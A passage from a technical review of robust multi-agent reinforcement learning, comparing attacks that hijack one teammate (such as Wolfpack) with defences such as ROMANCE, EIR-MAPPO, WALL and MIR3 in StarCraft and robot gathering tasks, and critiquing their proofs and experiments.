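The amount of computation grows quickly. For five Marines and one attacker, every update would require solving five optimisation problems, each with $12^4=20{,}736$ action probabilities to choose. Nisioti and colleagues suggest sampling the sets as future work. Their experiment used a network of two computing nodes that have to execute or pass on tasks without overflowing, so with one attacker there are only two sets to check. RoM-Q earned higher rewards than ordinary Q-learning and an earlier minimax method under all the attacks they considered.

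The choice of $C$ also comes before the choice of $\pi_{-C}$, so the formula values each state as if the defenders knew who the attackers were. The algorithm then stores policies suited to the worst set of attackers in that state. These policies may work badly if the adversary has taken over a different agent.

### An evolving population of attackers

In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present ROMANCE, which trains a team against many learned attackers. They limit how many actions an attacker can change in an episode, since a team can't learn much from battles it has no chance of winning. The attacker decides only whom to attack and when, and the victim then takes the action its own network scores lowest. In the earlier attack on a single Stalker, applying this rule at every step did almost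 as much damage as a learned policy.

An attacker with a limited budget of attacks tends to use them too early. ROMANCE therefore penalises the KL divergence between the attacker's policy and a reference distribution that rarely attacks. For example, with five agents, the reference might choose each agent with probability 0.02 and "no attack" with probability 0.9. The attacker's best policy multiplies these probabilities by $e^{\bar Q/\lambda}$, where $\bar Q$ is the value of the choice to the attacker and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Attacking a given agent becomes more likely than "no attack" only when its value is more than $\lambda\ln 45\approx3.8\lambda$ higher.

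A second term rewards the attackers for differing from one another, measured by the average KL divergence of each attacker's choices from the population's average choice. The algorithm also keeps an archive of attackers that were both harmful and distinctive, so the team doesn't forget how to resist attacks from early in training. Training alternates between the team and the attackers.

This gives the team more varied practice than a single attacker would. But the attackers differ only in which agent they target and when, because they all use the same rule to choose the forced action. Each attack also affects one agent at a time.

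### Inferring who is compromised

Loyal agents could respond better if they knew which teammate to distrust. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, train them to infer it. In their model, each agent has a hidden type $\theta^i$, which is 0 if it is loyal and 1 if it is compromised, and the types stay fixed for the whole episode. They describe earlier defences as maximising an average over the types before anything has happened (*ex ante*):

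$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\big].$$

Their method, EIR-MAPPO, replaces the prior $p(\theta)$ with the agent's current belief $p(\theta\mid H)$, given its history $H$ (*ex interim*).

Suppose a Marine initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a teammate is compromised. A loyal teammate walks away from a fight 5% of the time and a hijacked one 50% of the time. After the teammate walks away once, Bayes' rule gives

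$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.05}\approx0.53,$$

and after a second time the probability is about 0.92. The agents can't do this calculation exactly because they don't have access to one another's policies. Each one uses a neural network to estimate the types from its history, and the network learns from simulated episodes in which the true types are known. The adversary learns faster than the defenders, so the defenders always practise against something close to the worst attack on their current policy.

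Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, this approach does at least as well as the ex ante one against a worst-case adversary. The proof relies on the belief converging to the true types. Convergence may take too long in a short battle, and an adversary that imitates a loyal agent until the decisive moment gives no evidence of its type before then. In principle, an ex ante policy with memory could make the same inference, because the belief depends only on the agent's own history. The practical question is whether a separate belief network makes the inference easier to learn.

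The experiments suggest that it does. Li and colleagues compared EIR-MAPPO with a version without a belief network, with MAPPO, MADDPG and M3DDPG, and with a defence against false observations. They used the two-state matching game, a food-collecting task, and a StarCraft battle in which four Marines fight three. They trained a new adversary against each agent in turn. EIR-MAPPO came close to the maximum reward under attack in all three tasks, matched an ideal version that was given the true types, and did about as well as MAPPO when there was no attack.

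Replays of the StarCraft battle show how the other methods failed. With MADDPG and M3DDPG, the hijacked Marine walked away and drew two teammates after it, leaving one Marine to face three enemies. The team without a belief network sometimes retreated at the right moment, but it split its fire between two enemies. In one battle the hijacked Marine moved forward, and two Marines with half their health fell back as if it were coming to help. The enemy then killed a weaker teammate. The EIR-MAPPO team concentrated its fire and used healthy Marines to shield weak ones.

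EIR-MAPPO also resisted false observations, although it was not trained on them, while the defence designed for false observations failed against hijacked actions. Li and colleagues attribute this to false observations harming a team only through the victim's actions. Averaged over all the disturbances, EIR-MAPPO's reward was 25.45% higher than the baselines' in StarCraft and just under 6% higher in the other two tasks.

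The battle leaves a fair amount of room for error, since the three loyal Marines still face only three enemies. The adversary also controls just one agent, so the agents have to distinguish only a few cases instead of $2^N-1$. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* covers attacks on any group of up to $k$ agents and proves that a suitable robust equilibrium exists, even if the agents have different rewards.

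### The Wolfpack attack

A team can learn to survive an attack on one agent by having others come to its aid. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that targets these helpers. It works on teams trained with QMIX or similar methods and goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks a first victim at random and forces it to take the action with the lowest $Q_{tot}$, given what the others are doing.
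2. It computes the resulting loss, $\Delta Q_{tot}=Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf a)-Q_{tot}(s,\tilde{\mathbf a})$, where $\tilde{\mathbf a}$ includes the forced action.
3. It works out how one learning step in response to this loss would change every other agent's scores: $\tilde Q_j=Q_j-\eta\,\partial\Delta Q_{tot}/\partial Q_j$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
4. It turns the old and new scores into probabilities and picks the $m$ agents for which the KL divergence between them is largest.
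5. For the next three steps, it forces these agents to take harmful actions too.

The attacker predicts which teammates will help, before seeing who does, from how QMIX's mixing network combines the agents' scores. This prediction would fail for VDN, which simply adds the scores. All the teammates would get the same adjustment, so the ranking would reflect how evenly each agent's scores were spread rather than who was likely to help.

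The attacker also chooses when to attack. A Transformer, a neural network for sequences, predicts the coming states and observations, and the attacker estimates the total loss from starting the attack at each of the next 20 steps. It is more likely to start now if the predicted loss is higher than it would be from starting later. It can attack only once or twice per battle. Mguni and colleagues' Switcher similarly chooses a time and a victim, but a separate adversary controls the faulty agent, whose actions can be random or as harmful as possible.

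WALL, the matching defence, trains the team while the Wolfpack attacker is active. The team starts from a QMIX policy with a million steps of normal training and trains for three million more. Because the attacker disables the likely helpers, the remaining agents have to learn to step in. In one 2s3z battle, an undefended team lost every unit after an attack from the sixth to the ninth step. Under the same attack, the unaffected units in the WALL team protected the others, and the team won.

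### Win rates by attack and defence

The experiments covered six StarCraft maps, with five training runs for each method. RARL trains against one learned attacker, and RAP against several drawn at random. The "evolved attackers" are those from ROMANCE. All the learned attackers came from separate training runs, so no team met exactly the attacker it had trained with. The average win rates were:

| Defence | No attack | Random attack | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
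|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (QMIX) | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Training on random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL trained on Wolfpack-style attacks, so its lead against Wolfpack is the least surprising result. Its lead in the other columns is better evidence of robustness. ROMANCE trained against evolved attackers but won fewer games against them than WALL. WALL may have had some advantage from tuning, because the experimenters searched for the best settings of the Wolfpack attack on these maps.

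ERNIE's smoothness penalty gives a little protection against hostile teammates. Compared with undefended QMIX, it raised the win rate by 11 points against Wolfpack, 4 against the random attacks and 6 against the evolved attacks. On 3m, a battle between two groups of three Marines, it did slightly worse than QMIX against the random and evolved attacks. Training on random attacks, which needs no learned attacker, did better against Wolfpack than ERNIE, RARL, RAP and even ROMANCE. The variety of the attacks in training may therefore matter more than how harmful each one is.

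A test in the Wolfpack experiments supports the same conclusion. When the attack always started with the agent whose selection reduced $Q_{tot}$ most, it was slightly stronger on one map, but teams trained against it were less robust than teams trained against an attack with a random first victim.

Wolfpack is strong partly because it attacks more agents. On 8m, where eight Marines fight eight, it uses three follow-up agents, so one attack forces ten actions in four steps, while an attacker limited to one agent at a time could force only four. Choosing the follow-up agents well also helps, since the attack did less damage when it took the agents nearest to the first victim. Using four follow-up agents on 8m made the attack too strong for the team to learn from, and the trained policies were less robust than with three.

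Win rates varied widely between maps, which the averages don't show. Against Wolfpack, undefended QMIX won 84.4% of its games on 3s_vs_3z but only 11.4% on 8m and 10.4% on MMM, a battle between mixed armies that include a healing unit. WALL won 99.8%, 83.6% and 95.0% on the same maps. IBAL, another recent defence, trains teams against attacks that cut the dependence between agents.

### The cost of expecting betrayal

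In the EIR-MAPPO paper, Li and colleagues also make the MIR3 paper's charge of excessive pessimism, and add that an adversary is unlikely to control every agent. Win rates without an attack are one test of this charge, and they show that adversarial training can reduce normal performance but doesn't have to. Compared with QMIX, RARL lost about six points, RAP four and ROMANCE two, while WALL lost nothing. On RARL's worst map, 1c3s5z, its average was 84.0% with a standard deviation of 33.7 points across training runs, which suggests that some runs failed badly rather than that every team became a little more cautious.

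*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry about caution. Its main example is a Stag Hunt in which each player earns 5 if both hunt stag and −5 for hunting stag alone. A player who hunts hare earns 2 whatever the other does. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag is worthwhile when

$$5q-5(1-q)\ge2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q\ge p^*=0.7.$$

If a loyal partner always hunts stag and a hijacked one never does, the agent should cooperate until it thinks the chance that its partner is hijacked is above 30%. An agent that assumes the worst always hunts hare. The Marine in the earlier example, which initially put that chance at 10%, would cooperate at first and stop after its teammate walked away once.

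A common way to make an agent cautious is to subtract a penalty for variable returns. Hare is safe, so the penalty falls only on stag, and the condition becomes

$$10q-5-10\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}\ \ge\ 2,$$

where $\beta$ is the degree of risk aversion. At $\beta=0.1$ the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.74, and at $\beta=1$ it rises to 0.94. A risk-averse agent therefore stops cooperating with partners who are reliable enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The formula that *The Price of Paranoia* gives for this threshold divides the increase by the payoff range of 10 once too often, so it makes the effect look much smaller, but the direction is right.

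The problem is less severe when the players share their reward, as the teams in this field do. If both receive the sum of the two payoffs, the threshold without risk aversion falls to 0.35, because an agent that hunts hare now also bears its partner's loss. Risk aversion at $\beta=1$ still raises the threshold to 0.50, but a partner who hunts stag 70% of the time is well above that.

The proposed remedy, RATTL, applies the caution to learning instead of to rewards. The agent keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often its partner hunts stag. After hunting stag, it multiplies the size of its policy update by a trust factor

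$$\tau=\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

An unpredictable partner makes $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ larger, so a single betrayal has less effect on the policy. At $\hat p=0.7$ and $\beta=1$, the scaling factor is 0.83. Updates after hunting hare stay the same. *The Price of Paranoia* also adjusts $\beta$ during training, raising it when the players' welfare falls.

The paper claims that the trust factor lowers the threshold for cooperation, but this depends on the baseline against which the agent compares each reward. If the baseline is the agent's current average reward, the trust factor changes the speed of learning but never its expected direction, and the threshold stays at 0.7. If the baseline still reflects a long period of successful cooperation, the threshold does fall, to about 0.63 with a baseline of 5 and $\beta=1$. RATTL uses the mean of past rewards, so it can help an agent get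 through a temporary run of low rewards, but the effect fades as the baseline adjusts. Two of the paper's three predicted thresholds also don't match its own formula. For the Stag Hunt, the formula gives 0.68, but the paper lists 0.58.

The experiments are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Positive $\beta$ means risk aversion in the theory, but in the main experiment $\beta=1$ is labelled "risk-seeking" and $\beta=-1$ "risk-averse". Setting $\beta=-1$ makes updates after hunting stag larger but doesn't penalise variable returns, so the "risk-averse" version's failure to cooperate doesn't confirm the argument about risk-averse objectives. The partner in this experiment drew a new random strategy at every step, with no preference for either animal. If the payoffs were the ones above, stag would earn 0 on average against such a partner and hare would earn 2, so nearly always hunting stag,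 as the "risk-seeking" version did, would be a mistake.

A separate comparison fits the theory better. When 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise, risk-averse agents cooperated about half the time, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90%. But the risk-neutral agents' high rate contradicts the paper's claim that risk-neutral learners lose cooperation irreversibly under noise.

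None of these experiments included a hijacked partner, and a trust factor could make an agent slower to react to one. With the baseline at 5, an agent whose partner betrayed it 35% of the time would keep learning to hunt stag until the baseline fell, even though hunting hare would yield a higher reward.

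## Penalising mutual information between history and action

MIR3 is meant to protect a team against hostile teammates, although it trains the team only in undisturbed games. A hijacked Marine can mislead the others only through what they observe, so it has less influence over them if their actions depend less on their histories.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* therefore subtracts a penalty from the team's reward at every step:

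$$r^{MI}_t=r_t-\lambda\, I(\mathbf h_t;\mathbf a_t),$$

where $\mathbf h_t$ contains all the agents' histories, $\mathbf a_t$ is their joint action, and $\lambda\ge0$ is the price of a unit of information. The method first appeared in a preprint, *MIR2* (2023), and the journal version of 2025 adds more tasks and baselines.

The MIR3 paper penalises mutual information between histories and actions, rather than the more obvious choice of mutual information between the agents' actions, because a failing agent's errors first change the state and then reach the others through their later observations. Earlier methods often rewarded mutual information to improve coordination. PMIC, for example, rewards it between states and joint actions. The MIR3 paper warns that closer coordination can also let one agent's failure spread to the rest of the team.

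### A signal and a safe action

Suppose one of two targets is correct, each with probability ½, and a signal indicates which. Following the signal gives a reward of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The agent can also take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.6.

| Policy | Reward if the signal is true | Reward if the signal is false | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 1 | 0 | $\ln2\approx0.693$ |
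| Take the safe action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The signal is always true in training, so an ordinary agent learns to follow it. With the penalty, following scores $1-\lambda\ln2$ and the safe action still scores 0.6. The safe action therefore wins once

$$\lambda>\frac{0.4}{\ln2}\approx0.58.$$

An agent that plays safe earns 0.6 whether or not the signal is true, while one that trusts the signal earns 1 if it is true and nothing if an attacker has falsified it. If the signal is false with probability $p$, playing safe is better only when $p$ is above 0.4. The agent never sees a false signal in training, so it can't learn $p$, and the designer has to guess it and set $\lambda$ accordingly.

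This comparison covers only two pure policies. If the agent can randomise, its best policy at $\lambda=0.58$ is to follow the signal 85% of the time and go to the other target otherwise, which gives a penalised score of about 0.69. The safe action becomes the best choice only when $\lambda$ reaches about 1.22. At $\lambda=1.2$, the best policy still follows the signal 70% of the time, earning 0.70 when the signal is true and 0.30 when it is false. A moderate penalty may therefore make an agent follow its observations less reliably without moving it to an action that works regardless of them.

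The benefit also depends on the safe action having a high reward. If its reward were only 0.1, a large enough $\lambda$ would still make the agent choose it, and the agent would receive 0.1 in every game. If there were no safe action, an agent that ignored the signal would have to guess the target and would average 0.5. The penalty is useful when some action is good whatever the history. In StarCraft, attacking whatever is in range may be one such action, but attacking the weakest enemy requires knowing which one it is.

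### The algorithm line by line

Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the probabilities of all histories and actions. MIR3 estimates it with CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound. CLUB trains a network $T(a\mid h)$ to predict the agent's action from its history and then compares two averages:

$$I(h;a)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{p(h,a)}\big[\ln T(a\mid h)\big]-\mathbb E_{p(h)p(a')}\big[\ln T(a'\mid h)\big].$$

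The first average pairs each history with the action the agent took, and the second pairs it with an action $a'$ from another moment. If actions don't depend on histories, the two averages are equal and the estimate is zero.

With MADDPG as the backbone, each pass through the training loop goes as follows:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies, and the algorithm stores it in a buffer. All the agents are loyal.
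2. The CLUB network trains on the buffer.
3. The algorithm adds up the CLUB estimates for all agents, which gives $I(\mathbf h_t;\mathbf a_t)$.
4. It subtracts $\lambda$ times this sum from the reward.
5. It updates the critics with the reduced reward.
6. It updates the actors in the usual way for MADDPG.

For QMIX or MAPPO, the designer replaces the last two lines with that method's own updates. The trained agents use the same networks as ordinary agents, so they take no longer to choose an action.

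Adding up the agents' mutual information estimates counts shared information more than once. If two Marines follow the same signal, their joint action reveals the signal and carries 0.693 nats of information, but their separate estimates add up to 1.386. The penalty for responding together to a common observation therefore grows with the number of agents, even though focus fire depends on such responses.

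To save time, the MIR3 paper replaces the sum with a single estimate of $I(s_t;\mathbf a_t)$, the mutual information between the state and the joint action. It claims that this is still an upper bound because the state contains more information than the histories. For agents with memory, the inequality is reversed, because the state can influence their actions only through their histories. $I(s_t;\mathbf a_t)$ is therefore at most $I(\mathbf h_t;\mathbf a_t)$. Suppose a Marine sees a signal and acts on it ten steps later, when the state no longer shows it. The action then depends entirely on the history but has zero mutual information with the current state, so the penalty does not discourage this reliance on the past.

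CLUB can also greatly overestimate the mutual information. For an agent that follows the signal nine times in ten, the true value is 0.368, but CLUB gives 0.879 even if $T$ predicts the probabilities perfectly. For an agent that always follows the signal, the true value is 0.693, but the estimate has no upper limit. It is 2.30 if $T$ gives the correct action a probability of 99%, and 3.45 at 99.9%. With an estimate of 2.30, the agent in the example would switch to the safe action at $\lambda=0.17$ instead of 0.58. A badly trained $T$ that ignored the history would give an estimate of zero, so in practice CLUB is not always an upper bound.

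The MIR3 paper also proves that the value estimates converge, but only for a fixed policy and penalty. In training, the penalty changes whenever the policy does, so the proof shows that the algorithm can evaluate a given policy but does not establish whether the policy converges.

### The information bottleneck and the action prior

The MIR3 paper gives two explanations of why the penalty should help. One is that it acts as an information bottleneck, which compresses an input and keeps only what is relevant to some goal. Here the history is the input, the action is its compressed representation, and the reward defines what is relevant. The agent should use a piece of information from the history only if the extra reward outweighs the added penalty.

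On this view, the penalty removes spurious correlations, which are habits that depend on teammates without helping the task. *MIR2* gives an example from a simulated rendezvous task, in which ten robots must gather in one place. Robots trained with MADDPG learned to form a tight group and wait for the others to join. When one robot was hijacked and never came, they kept waiting. Robots trained with MIR3 chased it, although they had never met a hostile robot in training.

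An agent loses little reward by no longer waiting for a loyal teammate if chasing works as well. But much of a team's reliance on its members earns reward in training, and the penalty doesn't distinguish it from other useful information. A Marine is penalised equally for a unit of information about a teammate and one about an enemy's health. If relying on the teammate is more valuable in training, a rising $\lambda$ will make the Marine stop using the enemy's health before it stops relying on the teammate. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) even treats the loss of dependence between agents as an attack. Its attacker minimises the mutual information between two groups to break their coordination.

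The other explanation is that the penalty keeps the policy close to $p(a)$, the frequencies with which the agent takes each action overall, because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the two. The MIR3 paper calls $p(a)$ a robust action prior. An entropy bonus instead keeps the policy close to a uniform prior. An agent that always takes one good action therefore incurs no penalty under MIR3, whereas an entropy bonus would push it towards worse actions. The paper argues that moving towards enemies and attacking them usually works well in StarCraft, so an agent that falls back on these actions will probably still do reasonably well when a teammate fails.

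Calling the method "robust" overstates what it provides. MIR3 learns the prior from games with loyal teammates, so the most frequent actions are those that work well with such teammates. These can include actions that succeed only when everyone cooperates.

### The proof of the robustness bound

The MIR3 paper also claims that the penalised reward is a lower bound on the team's robustness. It uses control as inference, which derives a training objective by treating games with higher rewards as exponentially more probable. For undisturbed games, this gives the maximum-entropy objective. The paper adds the same quantity for games under attack:

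$$J(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\big[r_t-\ln\pi(\mathbf a_t\mid\mathbf h_t)\big]+\mathbb E_\phi\Big[\min_{\pi_\alpha}\sum_t\mathbb E_{\text{attack}}\big[r_t-\ln\pi(\mathbf a_t\mid\mathbf h_t)\big]\Big],$$

where $\phi$ marks the hijacked agents and $\pi_\alpha$ is the adversary's policy. The claim is that

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_t\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\big[r_t-\lambda I(\mathbf h_t;\mathbf a_t)\big].$$

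The derivation uses $\lambda=1$, and rescaling the rewards extends it to the other values of $\lambda$. The journal version corrects the preprint's misprinted formula for mutual information but follows the same steps.

**The adversary as a mirror image.** The proof assumes that a loyal agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of the action to the team, and that a hijacked one uses $e^{-Q}$. It follows that

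$$\ln\pi_\alpha(a\mid h)=-\ln\pi(a\mid h)+c.$$

The proof drops $c$ as a constant, but $c$ depends on the policy and the history. With two actions, it is −2.41 if the loyal agent chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and −1.39 if it chooses them with equal probability. This mistake is harmless when actions are discrete, because $c$ is then always negative and dropping it only weakens the bound.

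A more serious problem is that the mirror-image adversary is weak. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.9 to the team, it takes the worse one 52.5% of the time, while a worst-case adversary would always take it. The proof nevertheless substitutes the mirror-image adversary for the minimum over all adversaries. The relation between the two policies also holds only if the loyal agents already respond optimally to the attack, and there is no reason to expect this of a team trained without attacks.

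**The sign of the log-probabilities.** For the loyal agents, the proof replaces $-\ln\pi$ with $+\ln\pi$. This makes the expression smaller if $\ln\pi$ is never positive, which holds for probabilities. But for continuous actions, $\pi$ is a density and can exceed 1. If a robot picks a force uniformly at random from an interval of width 0.1, the density is 10, so the replacement raises the term from −2.30 to +2.30 and the inequality fails. The rendezvous task and the drone tasks in the journal version have continuous actions.

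The proof then drops the reward the team earns under attack, which is valid if that reward can't be negative. But this is the reward the bound was supposed to protect, and the bound now contains only the reward in clean games and the information term.

For example, two robots might have a choice of two fixed plans. They can push a heavy crate together, which earns 1 but fails if either robot stops, or each can push its own light crate, which earns 0.5 per crate. Both plans earn 1 in clean games and have zero mutual information, so the bound gives them the same score. If an adversary takes over one robot, the heavy-crate plan earns nothing, while the light-crate plan still earns 0.5.

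**Uniform histories.** To obtain mutual information, the proof has to combine the entropy of the agents' actions given their histories, in clean games, with the overall entropy of their actions, in games under attack. The difference between these entropies is a mutual information only if both come from the same games. The proof assumes that every history is equally likely when averaged over all attacks, in an attempt to get around this problem.

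The mutual information between a signal and an action depends on how often the signal appears. Suppose a Marine retreats whenever it sees a signal that appears once in a thousand clean observations. The mutual information is then only 0.008 nats, yet an attacker who can trigger the signal at will fully controls whether the Marine retreats. If the signal appeared half the time, the mutual information would be 0.693 nats. The penalty would use the larger figure under the uniform assumption, but the algorithm estimates it from clean games, which give the smaller one. So even if the assumption were true, the algorithm would not penalise the quantity that the proof relies on.

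*MIR2* concedes that the assumption may not hold in every environment and that the bound can be loose. The MIR3 paper compares the assumption to the coverage assumptions common in offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a fixed dataset. It acknowledges that its own tests, with one or two adversaries, violate the assumption, but argues that a uniform distribution over histories is desirable for robustness because it leaves out no possible attack. However, that distribution also includes impossible histories, such as a Marine crossing the whole map between two observations.

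There is a much shorter route to the same bound. If rewards are never negative and actions are discrete, as the proof requires, then everything in $J(\pi)$ apart from the clean reward is zero or more. Hence

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_t\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}[r_t]\ \ge\ \sum_t\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\big[r_t-\lambda I(\mathbf h_t;\mathbf a_t)\big].$$

This needs no assumption about histories or adversaries. It also works for any other non-negative penalty, so it gives no reason to choose mutual information. The clean reward, which ordinary training already maximises, is the tighter of the two bounds. The argument for MIR3 therefore depends on its experiments.

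### Tests with a hijacked agent

The MIR3 paper tested the method on six SMAC tasks with MADDPG and QMIX as backbones. One hijacked unit made the original maps unwinnable, so the experimenters added units to the learning team. Four Marines fight three in one task, and nine fight eight in another.

They trained each team five times, fixed its policies, and trained a new adversary to control one of its agents. They repeated this for every agent, which gives 20 results per method for a team of four. The baselines were M3DDPG, RoM-Q, ERNIE and ROMAX, which, like M3DDPG, prepares each agent for hostile actions by all the others. MIR3 was the most robust method on all six tasks with both backbones, and when there was no attack it performed no worse than the others. It also performed best when the adversary controlled two agents.

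In replays of the battle between four Marines and three, the MADDPG Marines advanced without shooting when under attack, and died. Those trained with the other defences mostly ignored the hijacked Marine but no longer concentrated their fire, and they also lost. The MIR3 Marines kept focusing their fire on the same enemy. This fits poorly with the idea that MIR3 agents fall back on actions that suit any history, because the MIR3 paper lists focus fire among the tactics that depend on history. The penalty was probably small enough to preserve this useful dependence.

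Larger battles were harder. *MIR2* reports that with nine Marines against eight, even the MIR3 agents sometimes attacked different enemies. With QMIX as the backbone, the hijacked Marine still drew the MIR3 agents back and forth, but less than it drew the other teams, and they eventually won.

*MIR2* also compared the adversaries from the baselines' training with new ones trained against the finished teams. The baselines did well against the training adversaries but badly against the new ones. RoM-Q's higher reward in training showed that the method had not found the worst attack on its policy. MIR3 can't have this problem because it trains without an adversary.

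Some of the baselines may have been weaker than they could have been. M3DDPG is designed for continuous actions, and the experimenters adapted it to StarCraft by perturbing action probabilities. They had to limit the perturbation to 0.003 because larger values stopped the team from learning to cooperate. ERNIE used only one gradient step to search for the worst perturbation.

The journal version adds two simulated drone tasks, using MAPPO. MIR3 again did best with one or two adversaries. EIR-MAPPO, which infers which agents are compromised, also did well, but not as well as MIR3. It identified unreliable agents accurately, so the MIR3 paper attributes the gap to too little practice in responding to each possible set of attackers.

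### Ten real robots

In a physical test, ten e-puck2 robots had to gather in a two-by-two-metre arena while an adversary controlled one of them. The experimenters transferred all policies directly from simulation and ran each method ten times from the same starting positions. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the best baseline's.

With undefended MADDPG, several robots malfunctioned and the group did not gather, although the method had worked better in simulation. With defences other than MIR3, one or more robots followed the adversary. The MIR3 robots gathered without being drawn away, but they did not chase the adversary as they had in simulation. *MIR2* attributes this difference to collisions, different physics, and inaccurate sensing and movement.

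The adversary's policy was also trained in simulation. It was the worst attack found there, but it may not have been the worst on the real robots, where friction and sensor errors changed the effects of its actions. The result is therefore better evidence that MIR3 still works when moved from simulation to real robots than that it withstands the worst possible attack there.

### Random disturbances

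The MIR3 paper also tested three disturbances without an adversary, on two of the StarCraft tasks with MADDPG. The first added Gaussian noise with a parameter of 0.3 to every agent's observations, the second made each agent repeat its previous action 30% of the time, and the third raised the difficulty of the scripted enemy from level 7 to level 9. MIR3 handled these disturbances better than the methods that train against a worst case, which improved only slightly on undefended MADDPG.

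The experiments with learned adversaries tested only hostile actions, not learned attacks on observations such as the one that made a single Stalker leave the battle. An agent that depends less on its history might resist such attacks, as in the example with the signal. But the penalty measures average dependence over clean games, while an observation attacker looks for the few readings that change the agent's action the most. Relying on the rare retreat signal would add almost nothing to the penalty during training, yet the signal would be an ideal target for an attacker.

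### Training time and the choice of λ

MIR3 usually adds little to training time. The MIR3 paper measured the following increases over the backbone:

| Task | Backbone | Additional time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous, ten robots | MADDPG | 3.28% |
| 2s4z against 2s3z | MADDPG | 9.72% |
| Four Marines against three | MADDPG | 10.71% |
| Four Marines against three | QMIX | 17.39% |
| Nine Marines against eight | MADDPG | 54.76% |

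The figure for nine Marines is clearly outside the 3% to 17% range of the other tasks. Methods that model adversaries took 21% to 149% longer than MIR3. However, the measurements for short StarCraft episodes are noisy. On the four-Marine task, *MIR2* reports 0.24 seconds per epoch for MADDPG and 0.31 for its own method, 29% more, but the spread of each measurement is larger than the difference.

Choosing $\lambda$ is harder. With MADDPG on the four-Marine task, values up to $5\times10^{-4}$ improved robustness and slightly raised the reward without an attack. Both collapsed at higher values, so the best value was just below the point of failure. *MIR2* used $5\times10^{-4}$ for StarCraft with MADDPG, $10^{-4}$ with QMIX, and $5\times10^{-5}$ for rendezvous, so a value that works in one setting may not suit another.

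The MIR3 paper explains the collapse by saying that a large $\lambda$ prevents the agents from using any information from their histories. But the penalty seems too small to do this. Each Marine in this battle has nine actions, so the true mutual information for four Marines can't exceed $4\ln9\approx8.8$ per step. At $\lambda=0.001$, the penalty over a battle of the maximum 150 steps would be at most 1.3. If rewards are scaled as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where a team that nearly always won earned 20, the agents would lose far more reward by ignoring their histories than they would gain by avoiding the penalty. Either CLUB's estimate is much larger than the true mutual information, which is possible for nearly deterministic policies, or the penalty interferes with learning in some other way. Three other estimators also gave reasonable robustness, though CLUB did best.

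The experimenters compared values of $\lambda$ by testing the trained teams with and without an attack. MIR3 trains a team without an adversary, but a designer who chooses $\lambda$ in the same way still has to train adversaries for these tests.

The experiments also lack a team trained with an entropy bonus of similar strength in place of the information penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from penalising mutual information and how much from regularising the policy at all. The comparison also omits ROMANCE and WALL, which did best against most of the attacks in the Wolfpack experiments. MIR3's developers ran all of these tests, and there doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet.

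## Training against attacks that cut the dependence between agents

Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning (IBAL), by Lee and colleagues, also uses mutual information, but here the attacker, rather than the policy, minimises it. During training, the attacker hides parts of the team from one another and makes some agents act in ways that reveal little about the rest. The team keeps its ordinary reward and has to learn to win under these attacks. IBAL's attacker does not use reward, unlike those in ROMANCE and Wolfpack, which choose actions that lower the team's expected return.

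### Two kinds of influence

Lee and colleagues split the agents into a group $G_1$ and the rest, $G_2$. They measure the influence of $G_2$'s actions on $G_1$ by conditional mutual information, which here means what those actions reveal beyond what the agents' histories $\mathbf h_t$ already show. It has two parts:

$$I(\mathbf o^{G_1}_{t+1},\mathbf a^{G_1}_t;\mathbf a^{G_2}_t\mid\mathbf h_t)=I(\mathbf o^{G_1}_{t+1};\mathbf a^{G_2}_t\mid\mathbf a^{G_1}_t,\mathbf h_t)+I(\mathbf a^{G_1}_t;\mathbf a^{G_2}_t\mid\mathbf h_t).$$

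The first part, the observation term, is large when $G_2$'s actions change what $G_1$ sees next, for example when a Marine walks into a teammate's view. The second, the action term, is meant to be large when the two groups coordinate, so that one group's actions help predict the other's.

As written, though, the action term is zero for any team with decentralised policies. Each agent chooses its action from its own history, without a shared random draw, so once all the histories are known, one agent's action gives no further information about another's. Two Marines shoot the same enemy because each one's own history leads it to choose that target. In undisturbed games, any positive estimate of this term must therefore come from prediction errors in the network that computes it. The attack may still be useful in practice, but the formula doesn't explain why.

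### Hiding teammates

The observation attacker sets some of the numbers in an agent's observation to zero. For each agent $i$ in $G_1$, it gives feature $d$ the score

$$\sum_{j\in G_2} I(o^i_{d,t+1};a^j_t\mid a^i_t,\mathbf h_t)$$

and masks the $L$ features with the highest scores. The algorithm estimates these scores with CLUB from time to time and stores them for each pair of agents. When the groups change, it only has to add up different scores.

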